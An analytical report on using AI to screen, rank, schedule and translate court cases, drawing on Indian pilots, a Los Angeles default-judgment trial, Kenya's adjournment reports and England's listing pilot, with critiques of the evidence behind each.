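The cost-benefit analysis in the e-Committee's plan has no entry for AI, so there is no official forecast to compare results with. The analysis estimates savings on paper, postage, fuel, software licences and trips to court. The only saving of judges' time comes from handling traffic fines online, which would free 45 of the 50 judges assumed to be doing that work.

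In a case study written for a government body that trains officials, Nirmal credits software that ranks cases by urgency with "measurable reductions in backlog in pilot courts". The claim deserves little weight because the passage names no court and gives no number, and the government's list of pilots includes no software of that kind.

Phase III may still get a proper evaluation. Its plan calls for an outside one, either midway or at the end, and sets quarterly targets for each part of the programme. The National Council of Applied Economic Research, a Delhi research institute, evaluated the first two phases. In April 2026 the Chief Justice released a two-year report on Phase III, but the Press Information Bureau's account four months later still gave no estimate of time saved by any AI tool.

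### What the national trend can and cannot show

The backlog grew during Phase III, by about 33 lakh cases in the year to July 2026. The Bureau does not give yearly filings and disposals, so the clearance rate has to be estimated. The e-Committee assumed about 1.7 crore new cases a year when it wrote the plan in 2022. If filings were still at that level, courts disposed of about 1.37 crore cases, a clearance rate of roughly 81%. The true rate is probably higher, because filings have probably grown.

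The Press Information Bureau reports that both filings and disposals have nearly tripled since 2014. Much of that increase could be traffic tickets rather than ordinary disputes, if the Bureau's totals include even some of the tickets sent to online traffic courts. Those courts had received 11.33 crore tickets by mid-2026, up from 2.14 crore in September 2022.

Neither trend shows what AI did. Suppose 500 courts had Digital Courts 2.1 and it raised their decisions by 10%, an excellent result. At the average of about 730 disposals per court, this would add around 37,000 decisions a year, about 1% of the rise in the backlog. Changes in filings, vacancies or the completeness of the database could easily hide an effect that small, so neither a growing nor a shrinking backlog would be evidence of whether the tools worked.

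Comparing the pilot courts with other courts would be better, but it could also mislead. High Courts nominate the judges who test Digital Courts 2.1, and they may well choose judges who like computers and already handle cases quickly. Those judges would be faster than their colleagues even if the software had no effect. Courts also use different names for the same kind of case, as Menon points out, which makes it harder to check that two courts handle similar work.

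The e-Committee could avoid most of this by drawing lots to decide which courts get the system first. Installing it everywhere will take years, so some courts have to wait anyway. The early and late groups would then be similar on average in their judges, cases and record-keeping, so a later difference in decision times would probably come from the software. The courts' records already contain the filing and decision dates. Researchers would also need to check a sample of orders from both groups for errors, because a court can decide cases faster by making more mistakes.

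## Can AI screen and sort cases as they are filed?

Before a judge sees a new case, court staff check the papers, decide what kind of case it is and give it a place in the queue. AI can help with each job in two main ways. A classifier trained on past cases can score each new one, or an LLM can read the file and answer the questions on a written checklist one at a time.

| Task | How a classifier does it | How an LLM does it | What a mistake can do |
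|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that papers are complete | Estimates the chance of a defect from past filings that clerks rejected | Looks for each required item, such as a signed affidavit, and cites the page | Hold up a valid case |
| Grouping cases that raise the same question | Puts filings with similar wording together | Writes down the legal questions in each filing and matches them | Hide an argument from the judge |
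| Ranking cases by urgency or merit | Learns which past cases courts heard first | Looks for facts that make a case urgent, such as a person in custody | Leave someone waiting for years |

The risk increases down the table. Anyone can check whether a page is missing, but people can reasonably disagree about which of two cases matters more.

Court staff can read the questions in an LLM checklist and change them when the law changes, which is a big advantage over a classifier. A classifier usually gives a score without a reason, and its developers have to retrain it when the law changes.

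### India's filing-defect checker

India's main experiment in screening filings is a defect checker that the Supreme Court is piloting with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. *White Paper on AI* (Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers trained it on thousands of past filings. It looks for common defects such as missing annexures (the documents attached to a petition), incomplete affidavits and wrong formatting. A lawyer who files electronically can then fix the problem at once instead of waiting for a clerk to send the petition back. According to the Press Information Bureau, the checker is meant to find defects early, not to automate the decision to accept a filing. The Ministry of Law and Justice told Parliament in March 2025 that the registry was also testing a tool to help correct defects.

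Nobody has published an accuracy figure for the checker. In *The silent gatekeeper*, Daksh, an Indian research organisation that studies the courts, complains that there is no public data on the checker's errors by case type or language, and no count of false alarms. Daksh adds that litigants have no way to ask why the checker flagged their case.

A single accuracy figure wouldn't be enough to judge the checker. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 petitions have a defect, and the checker catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It would raise 270 correct flags and 70 false ones, so about one flag in five would be wrong. The court needs to know both the share of defects caught and the share of sound petitions flagged, because missed defects waste the registry's time and false alarms waste the litigants' time.

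A false alarm does little harm if the lawyer can ignore it, but a lot if the software refuses the filing. Suppose the cloth supplier sues the tailor on the last day the law allows, and the software reads a faint scan of her invoices as a missing annexure. If the court doesn't accept her claim that day, she may lose the right to sue.

Even a real defect is often a poor reason to turn a case away. In November 2025 the Supreme Court held that a defective affidavit in an insolvency application was curable and did not justify summary dismissal, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Weekly Round-Up* (2025). A checker that rejected every filing with a defective affidavit would be stricter than the law. Courts can prevent this by letting the software warn but never refuse, counting the filing from when the party first submits it, and having a clerk review any flag the party disputes.

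A version for the district courts could matter more because they have most of the backlog, but many of the documents missing there are probably reports that did not exist when the case began.

### What Los Angeles found in its debt cases

The best evidence on AI screening comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles, the largest trial court in the United States. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the court's judges and staff lawyers on cases brought by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases. In the rest, only the court can catch that a debt is too old or the amount is wrong.

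The court's staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. They spend an average of four minutes on each, checking a file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements.

To see how well this was working, the researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. Three law students reviewed each case separately, taking about 14 minutes each, and the researchers used the majority view. They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. They also found that the court should have reduced the amount in 10% and required the claimant to correct the papers first in 32%.

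The 4% represents only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. Across 30,000 requests, that would be 600 to 2,400 judgments a year that the court should have refused. The audit also contains some error, because pairs of students disagreed in 3% to 12% of cases on five of the seven requirements it covered. But the court was clearly letting defective requests through. Among 92 cases that the researchers had sampled as requests, it refused none on the grounds they studied, although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment.

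### How the Default Assistant works

The researchers then built a tool called the Default Assistant to check the same seven requirements. These include proof of the balance, the date of the last payment and the chain of sales by which the claimant came to own the debt. For each one, the tool goes through five steps:

1. It runs text recognition on the scanned file.
2. A search picks out the 4 or 10 pages most likely to be relevant.
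3. An LLM copies out the quotes and tables that bear on the requirement.
4. Ordinary software looks for each quote in the original file, discards any it can't find, and replaces the others with the exact original wording.
5. The LLM receives the remaining quotes and answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the pages.

This is retrieval-augmented generation with an extra check. The software verifies the quotes before the LLM answers, so an invented quote is unlikely to reach the user. The search can still miss the right page, and the LLM can misread a genuine quote, so answers still need checking. The links let a lawyer check a highlighted date much faster than she could find it in 55 pages.

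The tool would not help with one common injustice, in which a defendant never knew about the case, because the seven requirements do not include the defendant actually receiving the summons.

### The trial with law students

Worledge and colleagues tested the tool with 66 law students. The students had 80 minutes of training, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Everyone had the same checklist and reviewed 12 cases, with ten minutes at most for each.

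Students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate. They got about 94% of the requirements right, compared with 88% for the others, so they made roughly half as many mistakes. They were also 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The tool helped most when the answer had to be found in a long file. Errors about the balance of the debt, for example, fell by 62%.

Much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer valid claims. When a case had no minor defects, students without the tool still found fault with it 31% of the time, compared with 18% for those with the tool. That is good for claimants, but the Los Angeles court already rejects hardly anything, so it matters more there whether the tool helps people catch defects. The evidence for that is thin. In 11 reviews where the case should have failed outright, students with the tool caught the problem nine times and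 those without it eight times. The results for inflated amounts are more encouraging. Students with the tool caught 17 out of 18, compared with 11 for those without it, although they also questioned slightly more of the correct amounts.

Some students accepted the tool's mistakes in cases that students without it got right. There were only a few such cases, spread across the requirements. Students using the tool caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost from the bad. But the tool alone was right about 93% of the time, so having people check it raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

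The students also checked the tool's output under good conditions. They had up to ten minutes for each case, while court staff spend four, and they used the tool for a single session. Someone who has seen it be right 200 times in a row may well stop opening the links. But court staff have much more experience with these files and might catch mistakes that students miss. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which should show how people's attention changes over time.

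The trial used GPT-4.1, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2025 and has since replaced with much stronger models. The tool would probably make fewer mistakes with one of these. It is hard to predict whether people would catch a larger or smaller share of those mistakes, because rarer mistakes are easier to miss.

The researchers also tested whether the tool treats people differently by race or gender. In 155 cases, they replaced the defendant's name throughout the file with names that Americans tend to associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white men or women. The tool's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. This is reassuring, and it makes sense because the task is mostly finding dates and amounts. But the researchers did not change addresses or spending patterns, which can also reveal a person's background. And they tested only the tool, so we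 don't know whether the people using it treat defendants equally.

### Fewer hours or fewer wrong judgments?

Handling 30,000 requests a year at four minutes each takes 2,000 hours, roughly one lawyer's full-time job. If the tool made court staff 25.9% faster, the court would save about 520 hours, or a quarter of that job. That would help, but it wouldn't make a large difference to a court of that size.

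Even that saving is uncertain. The students with the tool took about 4.3 minutes to check all seven requirements, slightly longer than court staff now spend on a whole case. Staff are more practised and might be faster with the tool, but if they checked as carefully as the students did, they might save no time.

The larger gain is probably in accuracy. If the audit's rates hold, the court wrongly grants about 1,200 default judgments a year and awards too much in about 3,000. Catching half of these errors would spare 600 people a judgment the law does not allow and reduce what another 1,500 owe. These judgments can lead to wage deductions, so they matter far more to the people involved than 520 hours of staff time.

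Better screening could also make the queue longer. If the court sent back every request that needed correcting, about 9,600 a year would return for a second review. The court would look slower in its statistics even though it was doing its job better, which is another reason not to judge a screening tool by the clearance rate.

### Grouping cases that look alike

Grouping similar cases can save much more time than checking papers. Suppose 300 landowners challenge the compensation they received for land the government took for a highway. If each case needs two hours of a judge's time, hearing them separately takes 600 hours. If the judge instead spends ten hours on one leading case and ten minutes applying the result to each of the others, the total is about 60 hours. Courts in Brazil and Germany already use software to group mass claims like these. In India, Daksh reports that a commercial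 product called Nyaay AI offers grouping and defect detection, and that the Supreme Court and 16 of the 25 High Courts reportedly use it.

Grouping the cases is risky if one of the 300 is different. Suppose one landowner also argues that officials measured her plot wrongly. Her lawyer drafted all 300 petitions from the same template, so hers is 95% identical to the rest. A classifier that compares wording would put it in the group with high confidence, and the judge might apply the leading decision without noticing the extra argument. The court would then never rule on her measurement claim.

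An LLM that lists the arguments in each petition has a better chance of noticing the additional argument, though it could still miss it. The court should therefore tell each party which group their case is in and which case will decide it, and give them an easy way to object before that decision. It should also review the groups once the defences arrive, because at filing the software has only the claimant's side. Two claims over bounced cheques may look the same until one defendant replies that someone stole his chequebook.

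### Ranking cases by urgency

Developers need past cases labeled by urgency to train a classifier to rank new ones, but courts don't usually record urgency. So the developers use something else they can measure, and the classifier learns to predict that instead.

*LLMPR* (Gayen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy above 99% for models that rank Indian Supreme Court petitions by urgency, but this is no evidence that the models can recognise an urgent case. The study measured urgency by the number of days, *d*, between filing and the first hearing, and based each petition's score on 1/*d*². A petition heard after 10 days would score 0.01, and one heard after 100 days would score 0.0001. But the models also received *d* as an input, and working out 1/*d*² from *d* is simple arithmetic. This also explains why adding the text of the cases made almost no difference.

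The method couldn't work on a new petition anyway, because nobody knows *d* until the first hearing. Several of the text samples that Gayen and colleagues print open with a judge's name and the words "Leave granted", so they come from judgments, which also don't exist when a case is filed.

Even if these mistakes were fixed, the model would still copy the court's past priorities. If the registry misplaced a prisoner's petition for 400 days, that petition would go into the training data as one of the least urgent. The model could then rank similar petitions near the bottom of the list.

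In the Mexican state of Zacatecas, prosecutors have software that lists 300 open cases each week as likely to finish within six months, according to *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (Camacho Osnay and Hernández, 2026). On past data, about 74% of the listed cases did finish in that time. This could help prosecutors close more files, but the software ranks cases by how easy they are to finish rather than by how much they matter, so a serious case that needs a year of investigation would rarely make the list. The prosecutor's office plans a randomised trial, which ought to measure what happens to the cases left off the list as well as how many get closed.

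A safer approach is to rank cases by facts a clerk can verify, such as whether someone is in custody or faces eviction on a fixed date. An LLM can help find those facts in the file. The court should also set a maximum wait, after which a case goes to a judge whatever its rank.

Ranking cases by merit is riskier still. Gayen and colleagues hope that their system would relieve courts of "trivial cases, cases with the least legal basis". But the ranking would rely on an estimate of who deserves to win, made before the other side has replied. A petition may look weak only because the petitioner could not afford a good lawyer.

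### Rankings that nobody can see

India's Supreme Court plans to use AI software to list cases and assign them to judges (Goreja, 2026, *Supreme Court to deploy AI system for case listing, bench allocation*). The decision followed an internal inquiry that reportedly found irregularities in how the registry allocated cases. So the present system has serious faults too, and software that applies the same published rules to everyone could well be fairer than officials with wide discretion.

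But that depends on the rules being public. Suppose a lawyer notices that the court keeps hearing newer cases before hers. If the software gave her case a low score because it miscategorized the case, she can't find out, so she can't challenge the score. Daksh warns that most lawyers already don't know what the courts' filing software checks or how it might decide that a case isn't urgent.

Each party should be able to see the category of their case and the reasons for its place in the queue, and to ask a judge to reconsider. But if courts publish the ranking rules, lawyers will write their petitions to rank higher. If the word "emergency" moves a case up the list, lawyers will start adding it to their petitions. This is another reason to rank by facts like a date of arrest, which a lawyer can't change by rewording a petition.

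### Checking the cases that the tool passed

Somebody usually looks at a case that software flags, but there may be nothing to draw attention to a defective case it passes or an urgent one it ranks too low. A court that reviews only the flagged cases will therefore learn about false alarms but not about the cases the software misses.

To estimate how much the tool misses, staff can review a random sample of the cases it did not flag, without seeing its answers. Suppose the Default Assistant passed 25,000 of the 30,000 requests in Los Angeles, and a lawyer re-read 300 of those it passed. If six were defective, the court could estimate that about 2% of the passed requests, or 500 a year, had defects the tool missed. The true number might be half or double that, but a rough estimate is far better than none. The law students in the audit took 14 minutes a case. At that rate, the review would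 take 70 hours, a small part of the 520 hours the tool might save. A judge could check urgency rankings the same way, by reviewing a random sample of low-ranked cases each week.

India may allow its courts to do less checking than this. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) classes defect checks and the listing of cases as administrative work. Officials would normally have to take reasonable care to verify what an AI tool produces, but the draft treats that requirement as met if the tool does only administrative work and a central secretariat has certified it as reliable. Certified tools could therefore flag or rank petitions without anyone verifying the individual results. The draft does require periodic audits of every AI system, but their value will depend on whether the auditors look at cases the software passed.

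## Can better scheduling prevent wasted hearings?

An Indian trial judge's daily list, or cause list, builds up one case at a time, and nobody plans it as a whole. At the end of each hearing, the judge gives the case its next date, usually weeks or months away, and a clerk enters it in the court's software. Each day's list contains every case given that date, plus urgent matters such as bail applications. Staff group the cases by the step due, such as evidence or final arguments. The parties, lawyers and witnesses come in the morning and wait for the judge to reach their case.

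The lists are long because every pending case needs a next date. A judge who hears each of 2,200 cases every three months would hold 8,800 hearings a year, or about 37 on each of 240 working days. In a six-hour day, each hearing would get just under ten minutes. Nationally, courts listed 1.46 crore cases in April 2026, or about 35 per judge per working day.

A judge can note in ten minutes that a summons has not reached the defendant, but can rarely question a witness in that time. Judges schedule more of these longer hearings than they can hold because they expect many to fail. If a judge scheduled only what would fit and half the witnesses stayed away, the courtroom would be empty for half the day. Overbooking prevents this but wastes everyone else's time. It also makes hearings more likely to fail, because a lawyer who doubts that the judge will reach a case has less reason to prepare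 for it or to turn down another hearing at the same time.

### How software would build the list

Scheduling software would start from the chance that each hearing goes ahead and the time it would take. The process has six steps:

1. The court collects records of past hearings, including the kind of case, the step due, the number of witnesses, earlier adjournments and how long the hearing lasted. A court that records only dates would have to start recording times.
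2. A model trained on these records predicts how long each new hearing will take, ideally as a range.
3. A second model predicts the chance that the hearing will go ahead, using facts such as whether the witness has confirmed and whether a lawyer is due in another courtroom. Staff should check these predictions against results. Of 100 hearings with a predicted chance of 80%, about 80 should go ahead.
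4. Staff enter what cannot move, such as the judge's leave and legal deadlines for people in custody.
5. An optimiser, which is ordinary mathematical software, compares possible lists. It looks for one that fills the judge's day without too high a risk of sending home people who were ready.
6. The court gives each hearing a time, sends reminders, and runs the optimiser again when someone cancels.

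Only the two prediction steps need AI in the usual sense.

Suppose a judge has 38 cases tomorrow. Thirty need a procedural step of four minutes each, which takes two hours. The other eight each need an hour with a witness, and the judge has four hours left. The model gives four of the eight an 80% chance of going ahead. The cloth supplier's case is one of these because her witness has confirmed by phone. The model gives the other four a 20% chance. One of them is a robbery trial in which the police officer has missed the last three dates.

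The expected time is 4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 4 hours, which matches the time available, but the actual time varies because five or six witnesses turn up on some days and only two or three on others. The table gives the average result for three possible lists, assuming that one hearing's success does not affect another's.

| Witness hearings listed | Heard | Ready but sent home | Not ready | Judge's idle hours |
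|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Only the four likely ones | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The four likely ones and a fifth, also at 80%, from next week | 3.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The five-case list cuts wasted hearings from 4.4 a day to 1.3, which would save many people a day's wages and a bus fare. But the judge hears only about 2.5% more witnesses, because overbooking was already keeping the judge busy. A better list therefore helps the people scheduled for hearings much more than it reduces the backlog.

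The four unlikely cases still need a hearing, and if the court keeps choosing the likely ones, it will eventually run out of them. The prediction is probably most useful as a warning, so that a clerk can ring the police station a week before the robbery trial and find out why the officer keeps missing it.

### The Kenyan trial

The best evidence on reducing adjournments comes from Kenya. In *Making Information Actionable*, Chemin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested sending courts a one-page report on their own adjournments, which is much simpler than a scheduling system.

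The experiment covered all 123 of Kenya's court stations, sites that can hold a High Court, a magistrates' court or both. The researchers randomly assigned the stations to three groups. In the first, judges received the report. In the second, both the judges and the court's user committee, which includes lawyers, police, prosecutors and local residents, received it. The third group received nothing.

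Each report gave the court's filings, decisions, clearance rate and adjournments. It also listed the three most common reasons for adjournment, with an estimate of how much addressing each one would improve the clearance rate. At the Baricho magistrates' court in February 2019, "court not sitting" accounted for 31 of 76 adjournments in criminal cases and 16 of 29 in civil cases. Fixing this would raise the civil clearance rate by an estimated 27%. Courts received the reports through the judiciary's internal mail, with instructions from the Chief Justice to act on them.

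The researchers sent one report in February 2019, then four quarterly reports between August 2021 and August 2022. The 2019 report had no statistically significant effect, but the quarterly reports reduced the share of High Court appearances that ended in adjournment by 4.3 percentage points relative to the control courts. The improvement lasted after the reports stopped. Sharing the reports with the user committees made no difference, so the researchers concluded that judges were responding to their superiors, who use the clearance rate when deciding promotions.

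For hearings on the substance of a case, the reduction was 7 percentage points from a starting level of 18%, which is a 39% drop. The paper's introduction rounds this up to a half. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 14 points.

The reports had no effect in Kenya's magistrates' courts. The researchers suggest that these courts had less delay to reduce, since their cases took 562 days on average, compared with 1,575 in the High Courts. Similar reports may therefore help less in India, where most of the backlog is in the lower courts. The comparison is inexact, though, because Kenya's High Courts also hold trials, which makes them somewhat different from India's.

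The next table lists the causes of High Court adjournments before the experiment and how much each changed after the repeated reports, in percentage points of all appearances.

| Cause | Share of adjournments | Change after repeated reports |
|---|---|---|
| The court itself, such as an absent judge | 26.9% | −3.5 |
| Lawyer | 20.2% | −0.39 |
| Parties not ready | 19.9% | −0.17 (not significant) |
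| Parties not present | 19.4% | −0.53 |
| Witness | 6.2% | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Police or prosecutor | 1.3% | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Death of a party, negotiation or other | 6.1% | Not given |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from a reduction in adjournments that the court itself had caused. Before the experiment, such adjournments ended only 1.4% of appearances in the control courts, so the reduction of 3.5 points cannot be a simple fall from that level. Most likely, judges' absences became more common in the control courts during 2021 and 2022, and the reports prevented a similar rise in the courts that received them. That would still be a real benefit, but it would be weaker evidence that the reports can reduce a court's normal level of absences.

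One of the paper's calculations is wrong. The paper gives the average case four hearings, each with a 22% chance of adjournment, and puts the chance of at least one adjournment at 88%, which is 4 × 22%. If the hearings are independent, the chance that all four go ahead is 0.78⁴, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one adjournment is about 63%, and lower still if adjournments cluster in a few troubled cases. This mistake doesn't affect the results of the experiment.

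Cases filed in late 2021 ended 107 days sooner in the courts that received reports, a reduction of about 10%. Fewer adjournments explain only part of this reduction. If the adjournment rate falls by 7 percentage points and each adjournment adds a 91-day wait, a case with four hearings ends about 25 days sooner. The researchers suggest that one adjournment tends to lead to others, and that judges may also have worked harder in general. The measure includes only cases that ended by March 2023, within about 19 months of filing, so it leaves out the long cases that cause the most concern.

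Chemin and colleagues do not think judges simply got better at hiding adjournments, because clerks record the outcomes during public hearings and statistics officers check the records. That is reassuring, though the clerks work alongside the judges whose absences they record. The researchers also found no rise in appeals or early dismissals, but the result on appeals means little because the appeal rate in the control courts was already close to zero.

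An earlier draft by Chemin, Chen and colleagues, *Data Science for Justice*, reported that cases became 22% shorter when user committees also received the reports. It found fewer adjournments caused by lawyers, parties, witnesses and police, but no effect on judges' absences, which is nearly the reverse of the 2026 result. The newer draft uses over 14 million records instead of 9 million, so it deserves more weight. But because the explanation nearly reversed between drafts, the finding that the reports reduced High Court adjournments is more reliable than any account of why they did.

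### Working on fewer cases at once

A judge can also waste time by starting too many cases at once. Suppose a judge has ten cases that each need four hearings and can hold one hearing a week. If the judge holds the first hearing in every case before holding the second in any, and continues in that order, the cases end in weeks 31 to 40, after 35.5 weeks on average. If the judge finishes each case before starting the next, they end in weeks 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 40. The average falls to 22 weeks, and the last case ends no later.

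In *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use* (2015), the economists Decio Coviello, Andrea Ichino and Nicola Persico compared judges in an Italian labour court that assigned cases by lottery, so the judges had similar work. Judges who kept more cases open at once took longer to finish them, but the parties appealed the same share of their decisions.

The three then helped to test a remedy with the operations researcher Robert Bray, in *Multitasking, Multiarmed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary* (2016). Six judges in Rome's labour appeals court had been giving priority to the hearing that had waited longest, which spread their time across many cases. The researchers persuaded them to give priority instead to the case that had waited longest, so that they finished old cases before opening new ones. Over eight years, average case duration fell by 12% compared with 44 other judges, and the chance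 of an appeal to Italy's supreme court fell by 3.8%.

The six judges agreed to change, so they may have been unusually keen to work faster. The mathematical case for this order also holds only where each further hearing makes the next one more likely to end the case. That was true in Rome, but may not be in an Indian land dispute where a new heir appears every few years.

India's criminal procedure law already directs judges to continue a trial from day to day once witnesses have started giving evidence, until they have heard every witness present. Overbooked lists make this hard because the next day is already full. Hearing cases in sequence also fails if the next witness doesn't come, so an Indian judge would need a few other cases ready to fill the gap. Software could help keep that reserve small, but the change that worked in Rome was a rule, applied without AI, about which case to take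 next.

### Pilots in England and plans in India

England is testing AI to help schedule hearings in two of its Crown Courts, which try serious crimes. The pilots, in Preston and Isleworth, had begun by 24 February 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026). The tool, which New Law Journal calls J-AI, gives court staff better information about how long cases are likely to take, while judges keep control of the schedule.

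According to Britain's Ministry of Justice, the idea came from hospitals, where scheduling software matches surgical teams to operating theatres and updates the plan after cancellations. The comparison is useful for predicting how long hearings will last, but one side in a court case often benefits from delay, whereas a patient and surgeon usually both want the operation to happen.

The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, has said the tool "could really be game changing", according to the Law Gazette, but the government has not published any results to support that. The Ministry of Justice's announcement of 12 October 2026, *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson*, reports a record criminal backlog but no results from the tool.

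Sackman (2026), in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, told Parliament that officials would judge the pilot on administrative effort, the timeliness, consistency and accuracy of listing, the use of court capacity, and feedback from staff and judges. These criteria don't include fairness, so the tool could pass while making some groups of defendants or victims wait longer. This seems to be a wider problem. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports that a review of AI in the justice system found people were measuring its efficiency but not whether it helped those with legal problems.

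It will also be hard to separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes. The government has removed the limit on how many days Crown Courts can sit and is paying for staff in every Crown Court to keep cases on track. New national listing rules took effect on 1 October. If trials in Preston become more punctual, any of these changes could be the reason. Two courts are also too few for a reliable comparison.

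Court staff already do a version of the prediction step under the listing rules. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) explains that they must publish a provisional list four weeks before the trial week. A week later, they meet prosecutors and the unit that looks after witnesses to check which trials are ready. They publish a firm list two weeks before the trials. The court may well learn more from phoning a witness than from a model trained on witnesses in other cases, so J-AI should have to do better than these meetings to justify its cost.

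No Indian trial court has published results from AI scheduling. The Supreme Court has not yet carried out its plan to use AI for listing cases. Its draft regulations would also let courts use AI to schedule hearings, according to The Pioneer. Roy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts* that in November 2026 Bagchi, a judge of the court, proposed going further and having AI handle applications for early hearings, so that judges could focus on the substance of cases. But if a tenant asks for a hearing before Friday's eviction and the software gives her a date in March, she will lose her home before any judge considers her case.

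### Who loses from an efficient list

Scheduling software optimises for whatever target its designers choose, so a bad target can do a lot of harm. If the target is the number of cases completed, the best use of four free hours is always twelve uncontested cases of 20 minutes each, so a four-hour murder hearing is never scheduled. Under England's new rules, courts should instead set priorities by how delay affects the people involved, which is a better target but much harder to express as a number.

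Lists can also favour large firms. Software that avoids clashes has to work around the busiest lawyers' calendars most often. Unlike a lawyer who works alone, a big firm can send a colleague when someone is ill, so its hearings nearly always go ahead, and a model would learn to give them the best slots. If a bank is suing 60 borrowers and uses one lawyer for all of them, putting all 60 hearings on one morning saves the bank and the court a lot of time, but most of the borrowers will spend that morning waiting.

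Scheduling software that uses past attendance to predict which hearings will go ahead can make poor people wait longer. A labourer who loses a day's pay for each hearing is more likely to miss one. If his case has a 20% chance of going ahead on each date, the court has to list it five times on average before it is heard. With three months between dates, that takes about 15 months, compared with less than four months for a case with an 80% chance. If the software then lists his case half as often because its hearings usually fail, he waits about 30 months, even if the prediction is perfectly accurate.

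The court could use the same prediction to help him, for example by offering a video link or a fixed time so that he loses only half a day's work. It should also record who caused each adjournment. Otherwise a party whose hearings were adjourned because the judge was on leave could get a poor attendance score.

Control over the list is also a form of power. Choosing which judge hears a case may influence who wins it, and postponing a challenge to an election until after the next election in effect rejects it. In January 2018 four senior judges of India's Supreme Court held a press conference to protest against how the Chief Justice was assigning important cases. Software could reduce this power by assigning cases at random among the judges qualified to hear them, but it could also hide the power if an official can change the settings without leaving a record. Random assignment needs only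 a few lines of ordinary code and is easier to audit than a model that matches judges to cases.

### What AI would add

The Kenyan reports used counts and a simple statistical estimate. *Data science for justice* (Chemin, Di Maro and Kimalu, 2024) notes that they cost little because the judiciary was already collecting the data. If the latest draft is right, the reports worked mainly because they let judges' superiors see when judges were absent. A more sophisticated model would not have made the absences more visible.

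Unlike a monthly count, AI could estimate the risk that a single hearing will fail. An LLM could also read thousands of old orders and extract why each hearing failed, which would help in India, where many cases have no recorded reason. AI can also rebuild a hearing list within seconds when a lawyer calls in sick. It is unclear whether the predictions are good enough to be worth paying for, since a clerk with a table of past adjournment rates by type of hearing might do nearly as well. To find out, a court could randomly assign courtrooms to the usual method, the clerk's table or the AI tool, and count both the people who come to court for nothing and the cases that end.

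Courts can schedule around a judge's planned leave without predicting anything. The court itself caused more than a quarter of adjournments in Kenya's High Court, often because the judge was absent when litigants arrived. A text message the day before would have saved them the trip, and linking the leave calendar to the cause list could have stopped the court from choosing a date when the judge was on leave.

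India could send its courts reports like Kenya's without buying any AI. But its court software has no entry for an absent judge, so the reports would leave out the cause of wasted hearings that Kenya's reports seem to have been best at reducing.

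## Can courts rely on machine translation and transcription?

Witnesses in Indian trials usually speak Malayalam, Marathi or another regional language, but the High Courts and the Supreme Court work mainly in English, under Article 348 of the Constitution. Before an appeal, someone has to translate the testimony, the documents and often the trial judgment. The appeal judges then write their decision in English, which many of the people affected cannot read.

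Bad translations waste judges' time. In 2016 two Supreme Court judges struggled for an hour to make sense of a litigant's translation of a Hindi order and made him pay Rs 25,000, according to Bar and Bench. An hour is more than the average district judge has for each case in a year. The court complained again in October 2025 about the English version of a trial judgment, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Deplores Poor English Translation Of Trial Court Judgment* (2025).

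Missing translations can also decide cases. In March 2025 the Bombay High Court quashed a man's detention because the authorities had not given him an Urdu translation of statements in Marathi, Bar and Bench reported. Software could have drafted the translation within minutes.

The delay that faster translation removes depends on what else the case is waiting for. Suppose an appeal has 200 pages of Marathi testimony. A translator who does ten pages a day needs 20 working days. If software writes the first draft and the translator can check 40 pages a day, the work takes five. The appeal is ready three weeks sooner, but if the High Court has a five-year queue, the judges probably won't hear it any earlier. The three weeks matter when judges have called the case and can't proceed without the translated record.

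### Translations to read and translations to act on

A Hindi translation of a Supreme Court judgment is made after the case is decided, so it can't speed up the case, and the English text still governs if the translation is wrong. Translating testimony for an appeal is riskier, because judges who don't know the original language may miss a mistake and could decide the case on something the witness never said.

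The Supreme Court's translation software, SUVAS, mostly produces the first kind. Its developers trained it on legal texts, and it started with nine Indian languages, according to Bhaskar and colleagues. It now covers 19 languages by their count and 18 by the Press Information Bureau's. Neither account describes the model's design or gives a test score.

Bhaskar and colleagues write that SUVAS translated about 36,000 judgments into 19 languages in 2023, but the number probably comes from a target for Hindi alone. *Seeking willingness from Judicial Officers and Advocates* (Dudeja, 2023), an email from the Delhi High Court's registry, told the city's district judges that the Chief Justice wanted about 36,000 judgments in Hindi by 26 November. The number can't mean that every judgment was translated into every language, because that would be 684,000 translations and the government's total in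 March 2025 was about 83,000.

According to the email, dated 13 September, the Supreme Court wanted panels of serving and retired judges, trainee judges, retired translators and advocates to check the translations. The advocates would preferably have three years' experience and would earn Rs 100 a page. The district judges had three days to send in names.

The deadline left about 75 days, so the checkers would have had to finish 480 judgments a day. The per-page pay also rewarded haste. An advocate who spent 15 minutes comparing a page with the English would earn Rs 400 an hour, while one who skimmed it in two minutes would earn Rs 3,000. Any serving district judge who checked translations during working hours had less time for the trial courts' backlog. According to the Press Information Bureau, committees in the Supreme Court and High Courts oversee quality, but the Bureau doesn't report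 how many errors they find.

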